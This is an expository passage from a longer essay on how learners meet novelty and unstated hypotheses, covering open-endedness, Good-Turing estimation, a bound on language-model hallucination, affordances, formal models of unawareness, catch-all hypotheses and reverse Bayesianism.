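Prijatelj and colleagues use two thresholds, one for accepting a hypothesis and one for rejecting the whole set of hypotheses. If the observations meet neither, the question stays open. Their general definition relies on typical sequences, whose probability is close to the value implied by the source's entropy, and it can miss obvious departures. For a fair coin, every sequence of 100 tosses has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, exactly the value the entropy implies, so 100 heads in a row counts as typical. To detect such a departure, the learner needs another measure, such as the number of heads, which someone has to choose.

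Exact novelty also depends on the size of the hypothesis set. If the learner with three sequences adds a fair coin as a fourth hypothesis, no observation can rule out every hypothesis. A learner can therefore avoid exact novelty by including a hypothesis that allows every observation, although such a hypothesis predicts almost nothing.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

A source of pure noise keeps producing strings that nobody has seen before, yet after a while it has nothing more to teach. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore call a system open-ended for an observer only if its output is both novel and learnable. The system produces a series of artifacts, which might be designs, proofs or strategies. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected loss when it predicts artifact T after seeing the first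 t artifacts. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

There is always a less predictable artifact later in the series, but seeing more of the series always makes any given artifact easier to predict. A television showing random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the noise's distribution. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels can remain surprising, but it isn't learnable because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

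Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. They imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. The observer's memory also matters. Someone reading ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget what a derivative is and find the article on the chain rule harder to follow, so having read more articles no longer helps. Some systems are open-ended only for a time. In one project, an agent trained on billions of varied tasks kept showing new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off.

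These conditions admit some systems that few people would call inventive, such as a point that moves one step left or right at each toss of a coin. The best prediction of its position at a later step T is its position at the current step t, and the expected squared error is the number of steps between them, T − t. After ten steps, the error is 100 for step 110 and 200 for step 210, so later positions are harder to predict. After 60 steps, the error for step 110 has fallen to 50, so observing more steps improves the prediction. The random walk therefore satisfies both conditions forever. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing the loss, and an observer who wants to exclude the random walk has to choose a loss that ignores its position.

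### The chance of a new kind

A learner can estimate its chance of meeting something new without being able to describe what the new thing will be. Suppose the shelter photographs 100 animals, and 12 breeds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the next animal a 12% chance of belonging to a breed not yet seen.

To derive it, imagine n + 1 independent observations from one source. The last observation is of a new kind if its kind appears nowhere among the first n, which means that it appears exactly once in the whole sample. The observations are equally likely to have come in any order, so each one has the same chance of being last. The probability that the last is new therefore equals the expected share of all n + 1 observations whose kind appears exactly once. The learner has only n observations, so it uses their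 share instead:

chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once)/n.

Using n observations instead of n + 1 makes the estimate too high on average, but by no more than 1/n. Random variation matters more here, because the shelter could easily have seen nine or fifteen breeds once instead of twelve, so the 12% could be off by several percentage points.

There is also a Bayesian version, which extends Laplace's rule of succession. That rule in effect treats the learner as having already seen one 0 and one 1. Suppose instead that there are K possible kinds, and that the learner starts with θ/K imaginary observations of each, or θ in total. After n real observations, the probability that the next one is of a kind seen m times is

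(m + θ/K)/(n + θ).

If j kinds have appeared so far, the other K − j kinds together have probability (1 − j/K) · θ/(n + θ). As K grows without limit, this approaches

θ/(n + θ).

With θ = 1, the chance of a new kind after 100 observations is about 1%. With θ = 13.6, it is 12%. A source that follows this second model produces on average about 12 kinds seen once in 100 observations, so the Good-Turing estimate also averages about 12%. But for a fixed θ, the Bayesian estimate is the same whether 12 kinds appeared once or none did. The Bayesian model also assumes that new kinds never run out. With θ = 13.6, it predicts about 61 more between the hundredth observation and the ten-thousandth. If the source has only 50 kinds, the Good-Turing estimate eventually falls to zero, while the Bayesian estimate stays above zero unless the learner revises its model.

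Both methods assume a stable source, so neither estimate allows for rabbits if the shelter starts accepting them tomorrow. Both also ignore the order of the observations. Neither estimate would change if all 12 rare breeds had arrived in the past week, even though that might mean the source was already changing. Theories that nobody has stated are even harder to treat this way, because they are not repeated draws from a source.

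Both methods also need a rule for what counts as the same kind. If the shelter sorts its 100 photographs by species, cats and dogs both appear many times, and the Good-Turing estimate is zero. If it sorts them by breed, the estimate is 12%. If it counts only identical files as the same kind, each kind appears once and the estimate is 100%. The learner can calculate all three estimates from its data, but the data do not determine which one it should use.

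### Facts that appear once

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the share of facts seen only once in training to bound how often this happens. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

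Their theorem concerns facts with no pattern behind them. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all other questions. The training data contain N examples, each either a correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. Whatever the training algorithm, with probability at least 99% the resulting model's error rate is at least

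s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model and the training source give the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/w.

The singleton rate estimates how often a question drawn from the training source will be one whose answer was not in the training data. For such a question, the model can only guess among 365 dates. It could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but if the training source usually gives a date, the model would no longer match its source, and δ would rise.

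Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. The theorem gives a weaker bound for small data sets. With a singleton rate s of 20%, the bound is 7.7% minus δ for a million examples and 18% minus δ for 100 million. They also show that some efficient algorithm produces a perfectly calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher for large data sets.

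The theorem extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which covered neither questions nor the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier bound rules nothing out when the training text is large relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one also assumes something about how probable those statements are.

The most serious objection is that nobody has to use a calibrated model. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors of this kind. Kalai and colleagues accept this and say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which developers train just to match the distribution of text. Later training can move a model away from that distribution. They think many errors remain after this training because common tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten evaluations they examined in 2025 gave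 no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right improved the expected score. They propose telling the model that, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one point, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

The other conditions also limit what the theorem covers. Many facts that appear once or never in the training data can be inferred from others. A model that knows someone's year of birth can work out their age in 1990 even if no text mentions it. The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, although they expect more errors when it doesn't hold. A model that can search for a birthday need not have seen it in training, though it may still guess if the search finds nothing.

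### Possibilities that nobody can list

A learner can estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of thing only after someone has decided what counts as a kind. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that for some possibilities nobody can do this. They say the possible uses of things can't be listed in advance, so no algorithm can discover truly new ones, although living things constantly do. If they are right, more data or different hypotheses would not let an algorithm discover such uses.

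They begin with affordances, which are what an agent's surroundings offer it, whether good or bad. An agent can climb a step, and a locked door prevents entry. It is easy to accept their claim that general intelligence requires finding new affordances, as when someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.

Their next premise is that an object has an indefinite number of uses. A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), an earlier statement of the argument, adds that these uses have no natural order and concludes that no effective procedure can list them. This does not follow, because a program can list things that have no natural order. An English description of a use is a finite string of letters, and a simple program can print every finite string, shortest first. The list will contain every use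 of a screwdriver that anyone will ever describe, but most of it will be nonsense, and it is hard to tell which strings describe something that works.

A defender can answer that the strings have no fixed meaning until an agent with goals interprets them. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, go further and argue that set theory can't be applied to affordances at all. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) nevertheless treats an affordance as a relation between agents, objects and environments. Fetching, for example, relates dogs, sticks and the places where a dog can fetch a stick. This shows that mathematics can describe affordances among given sets, but it doesn't explain how anyone finds a use that requires a new set.

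Roli and colleagues also say that one use of an object can't be deduced from another. For example, no one can deduce that an engine block's corner can crack a coconut from the fact that the block makes a good paperweight. That is true, but a learner can start instead from the facts that the block is hard and heavy and has sharp corners, and that coconuts break when they hit such things. Roli and colleagues concede that a program with these facts could find the use, but they reply that the use was then already implicit in the program's ontology (the objects, properties and relations it works with) and so was not new.

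This reply sets a standard that people would fail too. Roli and colleagues cite Andrew Wiles's account of proving Fermat's last theorem as an example of insight that no algorithm captures, but the axioms of mathematics already implied the theorem. If a new result must go beyond what its starting point implies, Wiles's proof wasn't new. Without that requirement, the machine proofs that refuted Erdős's conjectures were new as well.

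Roli and colleagues assume that algorithms work deductively within an ontology fixed at the start. They compare this to building with Lego bricks, which allow a vast number of combinations. Adding sticky tape and a knife lets the builder make parts that nobody specified. A program restricted to whole bricks would miss these parts, but a fixed vocabulary can still be broad. A learner whose hypotheses are programs that predict raw camera data can represent a cut brick without having a word for it. A deductive program can also reach conclusions its designers did not know, because those conclusions depend on its observations as well as its code. Commenters in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* make a similar point about trained networks, whose weights record a history that nobody wrote in advance.

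Roli and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say that designers still choose a network's input variables and its measure of success. They add that a robot in the physical world also faces a search problem. Suppose the robot has to open a coconut and has only the engine block. It might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it gets no signal that this matters and that moving left does not. If success takes several such steps and none of them shows progress, the robot depends on luck.

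This is a real difficulty, but it concerns how long a search takes. If a robot can make ten movements and needs a particular sequence of twelve, there are a trillion sequences to search. It could try them all in principle, though not in practice. An animal without useful prior knowledge would face the same search. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* describes how evolution finds uses without listing them: some part of a cell happens to do something helpful, and natural selection preserves the variants that do it better. A program can use the same method by varying its behaviour and keeping what works. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can repurpose tools, includes instructions for generating six uses for part of an object, from normal use to emergencies. A program can follow these instructions without a complete list of uses.

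The last premise is that organisms escape the limit. Roli and colleagues base this on organisational closure, in which the parts of a living thing produce and maintain one another. They say this gives organisms goals of their own, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) restates this contrast between living systems, which make themselves, and algorithms. The contrast is open to dispute. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) reports Villalobos's argument that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can meet the biologist Humberto Maturana's conditions for self-determination. On this view, the machine and its tape form a feedback loop because what the machine writes affects what it reads later.

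Even if only organisms have goals of their own, a program might still be able to reproduce their behavior. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that observation may never distinguish an organism's agency from a sophisticated imitation. They prefer their account because it also explains how living things maintain and repair themselves. But a cell could repair itself by processes that a computer could simulate, so self-repair is not evidence that organisms can find uses that no algorithm could find.

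## Hypotheses nobody has thought of

A hypothesis can be missing from a learner's list simply because nobody has thought of it, even if it would take only one sentence to state. When the economist Oliver Hart planned his house, he did not foresee that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wanted it. If he had been unsure about the regulations, he could have called the planning office, but he was unaware of the possibility and so had no reason to call. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, point out that it would be absurd to say that such a person knows he doesn't know about the regulations.

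Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, defines unawareness as a lack of conception, not of information, and treats it as all or nothing, but people draw the boundary in different places. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her present decision without gathering evidence or reflecting further. By this standard, the people who chose to build Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 were unaware that burning coal instead would warm the climate, and someone who momentarily forgets about health risks while choosing a career is unaware of those risks. Steele and Stefánsson think the line between lacking a concept and being absent-minded is far from sharp.

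### Knowledge as a set of states

Economists usually model knowledge with a set Ω of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains. In each state ω, the agent considers some set of states P(ω) possible, and she knows an event E if E holds in all of them. The set of states in which she knows E is therefore

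K(E) = {ω : P(ω) lies within E}.

The event ¬E consists of the states outside E. Then ¬K(E) is the event that she doesn't know E, and K(¬K(E)) is the event that she knows that she doesn't know E.

In most applications, P sorts the states into separate groups, and the agent can tell which group she is in but not which state. So whenever she doesn't know E, she knows that she doesn't. If E is false in some state in her group, she doesn't know E in any state in the group, and those are the only states she considers possible.

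Other choices of P seem to leave room for unawareness. Dekel and colleagues use an example based on a Sherlock Holmes story. In state a, a man breaks in and the dog barks. In state b, a stray dog gets in and the cat howls. In state c, nobody breaks in and the animals are quiet. Holmes would infer from the silence that there was no intruder, but Watson doesn't notice its significance and still considers all three states possible. For Watson, then, P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}.

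State a is the only state in which Watson knows that a man broke in, so ¬K({a}) = {b, c}. State b is the only state in which he knows that he doesn't know it. In state c, he knows neither that a man broke in nor that he doesn't know it. Several economists had taken this pattern for a model of unawareness.

### Why the model allows no unawareness

Dekel and colleagues proved that it is not one. They let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, without specifying how to work it out, and imposed three conditions for every event E:

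- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. So U(E) lies within both ¬K(E) and ¬K(¬K(E)).
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of E in particular. So K(U(E)) is empty.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it. So U(E) lies within U(U(E)).

By the definition of K, the agent also knows whatever is true in every state, because P(ω) always lies within Ω and so K(Ω) = Ω. This fourth property is called necessitation.

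Now suppose that she is unaware of E in some state. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of U(E). By plausibility, applied to U(E), she then doesn't know the event ¬K(U(E)). But KU introspection makes K(U(E)) empty, so ¬K(U(E)) contains every state, and by necessitation she does know it. This is a contradiction, so there is no such state. Using ⊆ for "lies within" and ∅ for the empty set, the proof fits on one line:

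U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The statement "I don't know that I am unaware of E" is true in every state, so the agent knows it. But nobody can know this about E without having E in mind.

Watson's case fails in this way. Suppose he is unaware of the burglar in state c, so that U({a}) = {c}. He never knows that the state is c, and he knows this. Plausibility then implies that he is aware of the event {c}, which is the event that he is unaware of the burglar. Dekel and colleagues find it reasonable for Watson to know that he is unaware of something, but not for him to be aware of exactly what it is.

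Weakening necessitation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose only that an agent who is aware of an event knows trivial truths about it, such as that it either happens or doesn't. Then anyone aware of any event would know Ω. But the three conditions still imply that an agent who is unaware of something doesn't know Ω. So an agent who is unaware of one thing must be unaware of everything, and by plausibility she knows nothing.

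Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using states for two purposes. The analyst uses them to describe how the world might be, but they also represent the possibilities as the agent sees them. If the agent is unaware of an event E, then E should be neither true nor false in the states as she sees them, but in the standard model every event is either true or false in every state.

### Separate awareness and poorer states

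The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already published a model in 1988 that avoids the problem by treating awareness separately. For each state, the model lists the sentences the agent is aware of. She implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state she considers possible, and explicitly knows it if it is also on her list.

Schipper illustrates the model with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner is aware that a lawsuit might reduce the price by $20 but has never thought of an innovation that might raise it by $20. A potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. There are four states, depending on whether each event occurs. "There will be a lawsuit or there won't" and "there will be an innovation or there won't" are true in all four, but the owner explicitly knows only the first. In the standard model, he couldn't know one without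 the other, because both correspond to the same set of states. He is also unaware of the sentence "I am unaware of the innovation", because it mentions the innovation, so AU introspection holds.

The example also shows how unawareness can affect what people do. The owner thinks a share is worth $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks it is worth $100 or $120, so at a price of $100 neither thinks they could lose by trading.

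The list of sentences can represent many kinds of limited thinking. It can contain "A and B" but not "B and A", which fits someone who reads only the first few results of an online search. But the analyst has to supply the list, so the model specifies what the agent is unaware of but doesn't explain why.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead uses several state spaces, some with richer descriptions than others. For the firm, the richest space has four states, which describe both the lawsuit and the innovation. A poorer space has two states that describe only the lawsuit, another has two that describe only the innovation, and the poorest has one state that describes neither. Whichever of the four states is the true one, the owner considers possible only the two states about the lawsuit. In both of those, the buyer considers possible only the single state in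 the poorest space, so the owner also knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit.

This model satisfies all three conditions. The sentence "The owner doesn't know that he is unaware of the innovation" is true in every state that can express it, but the states the owner considers possible can't express it. He therefore doesn't know it, and the proof no longer works.

Some researchers do not accept that the single state space must be abandoned. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps it and revises necessitation. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, question whether the three conditions have to hold in every state. Some states describe situations that the analyst wants to model, while others only represent what the agent considers possible. In their three-state model, the conditions hold in the situation of interest, and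 the agent is still unaware of an event. One of the states she considers possible violates KU introspection, because in it she knows exactly what she is unaware of. Fritz and Lederman argue that this violation is harmless, since nobody claims that the state describes a real situation.

They also prove a new impossibility result that applies even to a single state. It assumes that an agent aware of "not A" is aware of A, and that an agent aware of "A and B" is aware of both A and B. Suppose she is aware of some event E. Since E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", she is aware of Ω. Since Ω is the same set as "not ∅", she is aware of ∅. And since ∅ is the same set as "∅ and F" for any event F, she is aware of every event.

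Fritz and Lederman answer that the assumption about "and" is wrong for some kinds of awareness. They distinguish paying attention to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. In the original Holmes story, a police inspector has not noticed that the dog did nothing in the night, though he has all the concepts he needs to notice it. A doctor in 1948 who had never thought of AIDS lacked the concept. Whether one state space is enough may therefore depend on the kind of unawareness being modeled.

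### A hypothesis outside the prior

Bayesian learners face a similar problem with probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e is

P(h | e) = P(h and e)/P(e).

Since P(h and e) can't exceed P(h), a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the learner observes. A hypothesis the learner hasn't thought of has no probability to update. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) gives the example of Einstein's general theory of relativity. If physicists had already divided all their probability among the theories they could state, Einstein's theory would have had to start at zero and stay there. A universal prior over all computable hypotheses would give every computable theory some probability, but nobody can calculate that prior.

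In 1970, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, which is true when all the stated hypotheses are false. It reserves probability for theories that nobody has stated. In *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz describes someone who finds pears in the fridge and wonders whether her roommate went shopping. Then she notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to her that a friend who grows pears may have visited. If her list of explanations had included "something else" from the start, the friend's visit could take its probability from that entry. Aronowitz adds that a catch-all is often psychologically inaccurate, since people don't always keep such an option in mind.

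### The missing likelihood

The main difficulty with the catch-all appears when evidence arrives. Suppose a learner gives h₁ a prior of 0.6, h₂ a prior of 0.3 and the catch-all the remaining 0.1. Some evidence e has probability 0.01 if h₁ is true and 0.02 if h₂ is true. These conditional probabilities are the likelihoods of the two hypotheses. Let x be the unknown likelihood of the catch-all. Then

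P(h₁ | e) = 0.6 × 0.01/(0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1x) = 0.006/(0.012 + 0.1x).

| x | h₁ | h₂ | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| 0.12 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 89% |

The learner can't tell from the evidence whether h₁ is about 50% likely or almost refuted. She also can't tell whether the catch-all has become more probable, which happens only if x is above about 0.013.

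For a few catch-alls, x is easy to find. Romanovskiy takes an example from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, in which the only stated hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the evidence is a positive pregnancy test. The catch-all is then "Mary is not pregnant", and x is the test's false positive rate. But if the stated hypothesis is the Standard Model of particle physics and the evidence is a particular particle decay, the catch-all covers every rival theory, including those nobody has formulated. In that case, x is the average of the rival theories' likelihoods, weighted by how probable each theory would be if the Standard Model were false, and physicists know neither the likelihoods nor the weights.

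One suggestion is to give the catch-all the average likelihood of the stated hypotheses. Romanovskiy objects that new theories often predict something very different from old ones. For example, special relativity predicted with certainty that light in a vacuum has the same speed for all observers in uniform motion, and averaging the earlier theories would not have predicted this.

Collecting more evidence can make the problem worse. Suppose the learner makes three independent observations, each with the same likelihoods as before under h₁ and h₂. The joint likelihoods are now 0.000001 and 0.000008. The probability of h₂ could be anywhere from about 0.002% to 80%, depending on the catch-all's joint likelihood. Any detailed body of evidence has a tiny probability under every stated hypothesis, so even a small reserve can outweigh all the stated hypotheses if the unstated ones would have predicted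 the evidence well.

Learners can still compare the stated hypotheses with each other. In the table, h₁ starts out twice as probable as h₂, and the two end up equally probable for every value of x. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn therefore proposed in 2016 that learners leave the catch-all's prior and likelihood blank and report only the ratios between the probabilities of stated hypotheses. In their example, a health inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella, and all five tests are positive. Each test had a 20% chance of being positive if the restaurant broke the hygiene rules and a 1% chance if it didn't, so the evidence favours a violation by a factor of 3.2 million. But five positive tests had only a 0.03% chance even if the restaurant broke the rules, which leads the inspector to think of another explanation, a contaminated testing kit. The ratio was correct,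 but it didn't show that either stated hypothesis was true.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that ratios were enough, because scientists only ever choose between rival theories. This is a fair account of how scientists decide which theory to work with, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to eat at the restaurant, who needs to know how probable a violation is.

### Objections to the catch-all's prior

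Critics think the catch-all lacks a prior probability as well as a likelihood. Before testing a theory, learners usually judge how plausible it is by its simplicity, scope or fit with other theories. Romanovskiy argues that they can't judge the catch-all this way, because nobody knows how many theories it contains, and a list of their names wouldn't reveal what they claim.

The philosopher Patrick Maher argued in 1995 that people can have opinions about theories nobody has stated yet. For example, someone may doubt that the next theory in a field will be simpler than the present ones, or may prefer to bet that it will be false rather than true. Romanovskiy accepts this for the next theory but doubts that anyone has a settled opinion about the seventh theory from now. A person who refuses every bet on that theory has not revealed a probability.

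The philosopher of science John Earman raised two complaints in 1992 about drawing on the reserve. The first is that each new theory uses up part of it, so later theories start with less and less. If the reserve is 0.1 and every new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth gets about 0.0001. Evidence would have to favour it by a factor of about 10,000 to make it as probable as all the other hypotheses together. The second is that taking a new theory's share from the catch-all leaves the old theories' probabilities unchanged, although a new theory can make old ones look much worse. Einstein's special theory of relativity did this to the rival theories of Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham.

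Both complaints are about how to redistribute probability after someone has stated the new theory. A better rule might answer them, but it would not provide the likelihood of the catch-all hypothesis before the theory is stated.

### A defence of the catch-all

Many philosophers have concluded that probabilities should cover only the hypotheses a learner has in mind. Shimony himself recommended treating each investigation as a small world within which the probabilities add up to one. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that this restriction is unnecessary, and that ordinary Bayesianism handles awareness growth well if it includes catch-alls.

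In her main example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. She argues that the rules of probability already commit him to a catch-all, "neither a novel nor poems". Anyone who gives a probability to "it will rain" also gives one to "it won't rain", and the catch-all is likewise the negation of "a novel or poems". He therefore needs the catch-all whether or not he ever hears of short stories.

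The usual objection to catch-all hypotheses is that nobody can assign a probability to a proposition without knowing its content. De Canson replies that people can know useful things about a proposition even when they can't state its content. For example, a book from a friend who loves experimental literature is probably something other than a novel or poems. Henri Poincaré described how people who see that earlier theories were abandoned expect today's to be abandoned too. Someone who finds that record convincing has a reason to think that the truth lies outside the current list of hypotheses.

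She also doubts that critics can say what makes the catch-all uniquely obscure. The reader can't list all the books that are neither novels nor poetry, but he can't list all novels either, and he could recognise a book of either kind. A person with no training in physics understands "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory", yet supersymmetry is a stated hypothesis. Many stated hypotheses also lack a clear relation to the evidence, so banning propositions that lack one would rule out much of what Bayesians want to model.

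On her account, learning about short stories splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still", and leaves "novel" and "poems" unchanged. Awareness growth then means getting better at telling possibilities apart. This resembles the poorer state spaces of Heifetz and colleagues, where the owner's states do not distinguish futures with an innovation from futures without it. Steele and Stefánsson instead let the whole space of possibilities expand, though they call the refinement approach more elegant.

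De Canson makes a good case that the catch-all is a legitimate proposition and that its prior need not be arbitrary. Her argument about the likelihood is weaker. Stated theories can also be hard to connect with evidence. Romanovskiy notes that the Standard Model's predictions for a real experiment depend on a very large number of assumptions about the equipment. But physicists can examine those assumptions one by one, whereas they have nothing to calculate from when nobody has formulated the theory. The person with the wrapped book has more to work from, because he knows something about his friend that bears directly on which books she would choose.

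A learner who can't find x can still report a range, as in the table. De Canson mentions such imprecise probabilities as an option worth exploring. A range avoids false precision, but it is often too wide to guide a decision.

Romanovskiy also denies that learners must always include a catch-all. One argument for including one is that a learner without it would have to bet everything she owns that no new possibility will turn up. He replies that the offer of such a bet would make her think of the catch-all, and she could then refuse. So the argument shows what she should do once she has considered the possibility, not that she was irrational before.

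### Knowing that something is missing

There can be a definite fact about whether a learner has thought of a hypothesis, at least once we define what counts as being aware of it. But that fact is only about one learner at one time. A person who has never heard of the Standard Model can ask a physicist about it, but has no one to ask about a theory that nobody has thought of.

KU introspection rules out recognising which hypothesis is missing, but a learner can still have good evidence that one is missing. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn which situations tend to bring surprises. In the 1920s, Australian authorities released a moth to eat an invasive cactus. It worked, but some other species introduced to control pests turned out badly. A modern conservationist can therefore expect a similar release to have effects she hasn't thought of.

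The philosopher Kyle Stanford applied this kind of reasoning to science as a whole in a 2006 book. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the theories they have considered. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of while failing to conceive of alternatives that fit the same evidence and that later scientists came to prefer. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position, and he called this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

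His argument is about the people who devise theories, whereas the older one is about past theories that turned out to be false. However well a current theory fits the evidence, the people who tested it may have failed to think of its strongest competitor. In Bayesian terms, the record is a reason to give the catch-all hypothesis a high prior.

The main reply is that the record doesn't apply equally to every question. Romanovskiy accepts the argument for very general theories, especially those about things nobody can observe directly, but not for science as a whole. Researchers still don't know whether syphilis was native to Europe, came from the Americas, or evolved in Europe from an American disease. But they understand the disease well, and failed theories of matter or heredity are a poor guide to whether the truth lies outside these three possibilities.

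The choice of record matters even within one field. Suppose a field had four leading theories before the current one, and each was replaced by a theory that its supporters had not conceived. Laplace's rule would put the chance of the same happening to the current theory at 5/6. But the rule assumes that all five theories had the same chance of being replaced this way, and scientists may have tested the current one far more thoroughly than the others. Even if they accept a figure like 5/6 as the catch-all's prior, they still can't calculate how far a new measurement should lower their confidence in the current theory without x.

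## Revising beliefs when a new hypothesis appears

Once someone states a missing hypothesis, the learner has to give it a probability, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what that should be. Suppose she gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then learns that the third is false. Under Bayes' rule, she drops the 0.2 and scales the others up to 0.625 and 0.375. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, split this update into two requirements. She must become certain of what she has learned, and her probabilities conditional on it must stay the same. Both requirements concern propositions she already had in mind. If she instead thinks of a fourth hypothesis, she has nothing to condition on, and her old probabilities already add up to one.

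### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When a learner becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of her old ones should stay the same. If P stands for her probabilities before and P⁺ for those afterwards, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B).

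Suppose she gives h₁ a probability of 0.6 and h₂ a probability of 0.4, and then gives a newly stated h₃ a probability of 0.25. She divides the remaining 0.75 between the old hypotheses in their old proportions, so h₁ gets 0.45 and h₂ gets 0.30. If she later learns that h₃ is false, ordinary conditioning returns the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the word "reverse".

The rule doesn't determine the 0.25 she gave h₃. If she gave it only 0.01, the other two hypotheses would get 0.594 and 0.396, and if she gave it 0.9, they would get 0.06 and 0.04. The ratio between those two is 3 to 2 in every case. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the new hypothesis's probability.

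*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that an extra assumption can settle some of what the ratio rule leaves open. Suppose a doctor believes that drug A never causes a rash and that drug B causes one with probability 0.4. She then discovers that A can cause a rash, with probability 0.25. The ratio rule gives 0.45 to no rash from either drug and 0.30 to a rash from B alone. If the two drugs' effects are independent, the 0.25 divides in the same proportions, with 0.15 for a rash from A alone and 0.10 for a rash from both. But the effects might not be independent, since sensitive skin could make a rash from either drug more likely. The doctor also has to get the 0.25 from something other than the rule or the assumption.

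In some cases the ratio rule is clearly right. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) describes someone who knows that an urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, and then sees an unknown number of red ones added. However many red marbles there are, black and white remain equally likely to be drawn.

The rule is meant to cover two kinds of awareness growth, which Steele and Stefánsson illustrate with a filmgoer who thinks that tonight's foreign film is either a thriller or a comedy. If it occurs to her that it might be a drama, her set of possibilities expands. If it occurs to her that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, she refines her existing possibilities by splitting each genre in two. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so keeping their ratios means keeping their probabilities. The philosopher Richard Bradley defended this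 in a 2017 book, arguing that finding one's categories too coarse is no reason to change one's opinions about them.

### Drawing on the catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, combine the ratio rule with a catch-all hypothesis and call the result open-minded Bayesianism. A new theory takes its prior from part of the catch-all's, and the catch-all keeps the rest for later theories. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior and likelihood appear in every calculation as unspecified symbols. The "silent" version leaves them out and reports only probabilities conditional on one of the stated hypotheses being true. A hybrid version follows the silent one as evidence comes in and uses the catch-all only when a new hypothesis arrives.

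Open-minded Bayesianism also addresses a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists often count long-known facts in favour of a new theory, but a learner who has already conditioned on a fact can't change any probability by conditioning on it again. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the new theory a prior as if it had been among the hypotheses from the start, and then apply all the old evidence to it.

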